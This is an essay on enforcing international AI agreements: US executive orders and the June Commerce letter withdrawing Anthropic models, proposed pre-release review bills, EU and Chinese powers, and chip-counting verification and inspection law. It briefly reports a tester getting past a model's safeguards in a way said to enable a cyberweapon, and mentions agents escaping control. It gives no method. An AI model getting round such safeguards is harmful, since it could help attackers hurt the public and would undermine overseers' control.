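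The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the system could therefore miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part. It could also miss them if officials define covered models too narrowly or have too little time. A foreign government that relied on an American promise to test models would face the same risks, and the next president can also cancel the order.

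President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report AI training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. This gave the United States part of the reporting system that a limit on training would need, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the new order, the Commerce Department showed how much the government could do without a licensing law. It told Anthropic by letter to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

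The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

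Commerce restored access for some trusted partners on 26 June, and Fable became available to everyone again on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations. Commerce kept the right to reconsider, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

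Commerce didn't publish its legal reasoning either. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the export rules, officials can require a licence immediately by writing to a company, without consulting the public. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. How well this fits an AI model depends on what Commerce was trying to control:

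- **The weights.** This is the clearest case, because a file of weights is technology that someone can export. But Anthropic's customers use the model over the internet and never receive the weights, so the rule would mainly affect the company's foreign staff.
- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack may count as controlled technology. To justify cutting off all foreigners, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers.
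- **Any use of the model.** Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't go that far.

Export controls could help the United States keep a promise about releasing models, since most developers want foreign customers. They would do little to enforce a limit on training, because a company with only American staff and customers could obey the June letter and still train a much larger model. The letter could also have obstructed cooperation with allies, because British government testers are foreign nationals.

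### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to grant that power temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

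Adam Conner wrote about the subject again in Lawfare in October. By then the administration had completed its framework for voluntary tests but refused to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

If the framework forbids developers to give the UK AISI early access, or makes them wait for American approval, the US government could block the joint tests it has encouraged in its own memoranda. British officials can't plan for that while the framework's terms are secret.

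Conner's description of the system as licensing fits how companies now behave, but another country would be unwise to treat it as a licensing law. Developers cooperate partly because they fear another letter. Congress has shielded most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, but a court might still find that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A legal technology firm has already sued over the June order. If the government lost, it could no longer stop a release this way, but its promise to other countries would still stand.

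Two proposals would strengthen the system. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the capability level that triggers a review while keeping the test methods secret. The government has long done something similar with encryption by publishing which key lengths are subject to export controls. The Atlantic Council would let Commerce restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding. Emergency orders would go to Congress within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence.

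A 30-day limit protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it could make an international agreement harder to keep. Once a developer has withdrawn a model, officials may have no new evidence to justify renewing the order each month, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Congress could allow longer orders when an agreement requires them and a court has reviewed the evidence.

### A bill that would make reviews compulsory

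The American AI Security Act would give the government clearer authority. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or any substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans.

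The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

The deadline would stop officials from blocking a model by ignoring it. But if the NSA were short of staff, the deadline could also let a dangerous model be released untested, which would break a US promise to test every such model. An agreement could allow for this by requiring each country to warn the other when a model is released untested.

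The NSA has staff with security clearances and knows a great deal about hacking, which would help it as the reviewer. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so a Chinese official would doubt that it wanted to examine a hacking model only for safety. Its findings would often be secret, so even allies might learn only that a model had passed. CAISI could run a less sensitive part of each review and share those results abroad.

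The bill also focuses on release, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before the review began. That focus may suit a law about public access, but internal models can cause accidents too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Other bills would create different powers. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would require developers to give the Energy Department information about advanced systems and would ban them from releasing a system if they refused. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

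For the largest developers, the power to stop a release matters much more than a fixed fine. S. 2938 sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, while the draft Great American AI Act sets a maximum of $1 million a day. The draft applies mainly to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to Mondaq (2026). A developer with revenue of $500 million would lose 73 per cent of it by paying $1 million every day for a year. One with revenue of $50 billion would lose less than 1 per cent, and might decide that winning a race was worth the fine.

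### What Brussels and Beijing can do

The EU and China already have some of the powers that Congress is debating:

| Power | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about incidents | State laws and voluntary reports | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | Network operators must report serious cyber incidents, often within hours |
| Examine a model | With the developer's consent | The Commission can demand access, including to source code | Officials can test many public services before launch |
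| Stop a release | Indirectly, through export controls | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Officials can refuse registration or suspend a service |
| Cap the size of a training run | No specific power | No specific power | No specific power |
| Punish a developer | Mainly for breaking export or state law | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Orders to correct or suspend a service, and penalties under cybersecurity and data laws |

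The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer then has extra duties to assess the model, protect it and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to stop or get a licence. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026. They apply to models that companies offer in the EU, so the Commission has little power over a developer that keeps a model in an American laboratory.

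Even a strict regulator may receive reports too slowly for a warning agreement. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines according to the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. If the EU promised to warn other states within 72 hours of a developer discovering an incident, only the two-day deadline would leave the Commission time to do so.

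China's rules are stricter for public AI services than for laboratory research. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials test mainly for illegal and politically unwelcome content, so they learn little about whether an agent could escape control. The rules don't cover research on AI that a company hasn't offered to the public.

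Chinese reporting deadlines are much shorter than American ones. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, most network operators in China must report a serious cyber incident within four hours. A break-in to other computers by an AI agent would probably count as one. The Chinese government could therefore learn of an accident long before the US government learned of a similar one, though Chinese officials would still need permission to tell the United States.

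### Counting chips and checking what they did

A government with all the necessary powers could limit training at home, but it would still have to convince a rival that it had done so. Researchers have concentrated on chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy.

Inspectors could begin with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They think following chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Future chips could report their own location by answering signals from computers around the world. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away,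 because no signal travels faster than light. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to send false replies from elsewhere.

Inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors would check that the unexplained chip time was too little for a forbidden training run.

Suppose two countries ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, more than twelve times the limit. Inspectors would have to account for about 92 per cent of its chip time to rule out a breach. If ten such data centres could be used together to train one model, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of their combined chip time.

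Hidden sites make this harder, because four secret data centres with 5,000 of these chips each could together finish the forbidden run in under five months. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, especially as developers get better at spreading training across several sites.

Each way of checking chips and records has gaps, which Scher and Thiergart assessed in late 2024:

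| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | How ready it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Chips that never entered the records | Usable immediately, if governments allow access |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Stolen keys and older chips without the feature | Needed better protection against tampering |
| Repeating part of a recorded job | The record matches the work | Work that nobody recorded | Needed a data centre that both sides trust |
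| Measuring power or heat | Unusual patterns of activity | Training disguised as something else | Unreliable against a well-funded state |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Chips can't easily join a large training run | Methods that need little communication | Needed only small changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What a chip is running, without revealing secrets to inspectors | Flaws in the processor itself | One version might take less than two years to design and test |
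| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff stay loyal or afraid | Usable early, with strong precedents |

Limiting connections between chips works because training needs far more communication than ordinary use. When chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one uncompressed set of corrections takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, while a page of text takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore let groups of 128 chips answer users' questions while keeping the connections between groups too slow for normal training.

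This would be less effective against reinforcement learning, because much of that work consists of generating answers, which looks like ordinary use. A limit on the first, largest stage of training could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, as Jared Kaplan warned a limit on perplexity could.

Using several methods would make cheating harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks: one built into chips, two that use separate devices attached to them, and three that rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer had a 40 per cent chance of missing a breach and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it only 0.4 per cent of the time. But a determined government could weaken several layers at once by controlling both the equipment and the staff. In 2025, many of the devices still had to be built or tested against serious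 attack.

Some proposals put the burden of proof on the owner of the chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off AI hardware when inspectors can't get enough assurance about its use, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. Under this rule, countries wouldn't have to wait for perfect verification technology, but a government would need the power to close a private data centre whose owner may have done nothing wrong, and probably money to compensate the owner.

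Promises about testing need a different check, because a developer could show foreign evaluators a harmless model and then release another one. Secure hardware could produce a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights during the test and compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a powerful state. A matching fingerprint proves only that the testers had the right model, and even a good test can miss a dangerous ability.

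### Foreign inspectors and the US Constitution

The United States has already worked out how to let international inspectors into private factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and allows inspectors from an organisation in The Hague to visit chemical plants. The United States joined in April 1997, but for about three years its companies had no practical duty to provide the access it had promised. Congress didn't pass the implementing law until October 1998, the Commerce Department issued detailed rules at the end of 1999, and inspections of American industry began in 2000.

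The main constitutional limit was the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm who had refused to admit a workplace safety inspector without a warrant. It added that inspectors could get a warrant without evidence of a crime if they had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

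The chemical weapons law follows that approach. Officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant and must show that the site is covered and that the inspectors chose it properly. If the owner refuses a *challenge inspection*, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, officials need a criminal search warrant. To get one, they must have probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime.

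An AI agreement could copy the routine procedure for declared data centres. Challenge inspections would be more difficult, because China might have intelligence about a secret American training run but refuse to reveal how it got the information, and an American judge might then reject the warrant application. Negotiators could reduce the problem by listing physical evidence that would justify a search, such as missing chips or unexplained electricity use, although the judge would still decide whether to issue the warrant.

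Trade secrets need separate protection. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a company's secret data can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it makes the company disclose that data. The chemical weapons law exempts confidential business information from public records requests. Companies can also seek compensation from the United States if international inspectors wrongly reveal their secrets. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required the president to certify that samples taken in the United States would never go to a foreign laboratory.

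The AI equivalent of that last rule would let inspectors examine weights and logs in an American building but not take copies home. Chemical companies can also cover equipment unrelated to an inspection. AI developers would find this harder, because the code and data that prove what a training run did are often what they most want to keep secret. With secure processors, inspectors could learn whether a run broke the rules without seeing its code.

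The law also lets a president refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, although the convention gives countries no such right. If Congress put the same clause in a law on AI, a president could use it to block inspections of almost any frontier developer, since officials already describe these companies' models as national security assets. China would expect the same freedom, and inspectors would see only data centres that neither government considered important.

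The strength of this precedent is open to dispute. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that great powers have never accepted monitoring as intrusive as the nuclear inspections they support for other countries. They also find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. American and Chinese chemical plants do admit international inspectors, but both countries had other weapons to replace the chemical weapons they gave up, and neither has an obvious substitute for advanced AI.

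### Does the regulator have to be independent?

*A Narrow Path*, the plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, would give most of the necessary powers to a regulator in each country. The regulator would enforce the plan's licences and its ban on AI that improves AI, and would approve a model's release only if the developer could show that the model was safe. It could stop a training run, permanently revoke a licence and have individuals prosecuted. In extreme cases it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

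The plan says these regulators should be adequately independent of political decisions. Otherwise a minister could protect a favoured company, or decide that falling behind a rival country was worse than breaking the treaty.

A critic who examined the plan from the standpoint of Chinese politics thinks such independence is unrealistic in China, where regulators answer to political leaders and face pressure from local governments and powerful companies. A regulator might first overlook an under-reported training run, then accept a weak safety test, and gradually lose track of what a developer was building.

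Local officials could obstruct an AI agreement as much as national ones. When China tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. This changed only after the central government sent its own inspection teams. AI developers and large data centres bring provinces similar investment and prestige, so local officials would have a similar reason to warn companies before inspectors arrived.

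The critic would require regulators to be competent and to produce results that outsiders can check, rather than requiring them to be independent. China's civil nuclear industry is the critic's model. Its regulators belong to Party-led ministries, but they have technical expertise and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. For AI, Beijing could send central teams to inspect data centres. The treaty organisation could provide equipment and training, which would help local officials and let it see what they were doing. The Communist Party's committees inside companies might enforce the rules too, if the Party's leaders supported them.

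Central control would help only while those leaders wanted to keep the agreement, because they could use the same chain of command to organise cheating. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks. China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which of its civilian facilities the agency may inspect, whereas a limit on training would have to cover every large data centre.

Still, the critic's standard is better than independence, and not just for China. The White House's quick removal of CAISI's head in April suggests that a treaty that required independent regulators might exclude the United States as well. Negotiators could instead require each regulator to give foreign inspectors the same chip counts and training records it uses. The inspectors would then have a chance to find any breach by a favoured company that the regulator overlooked.
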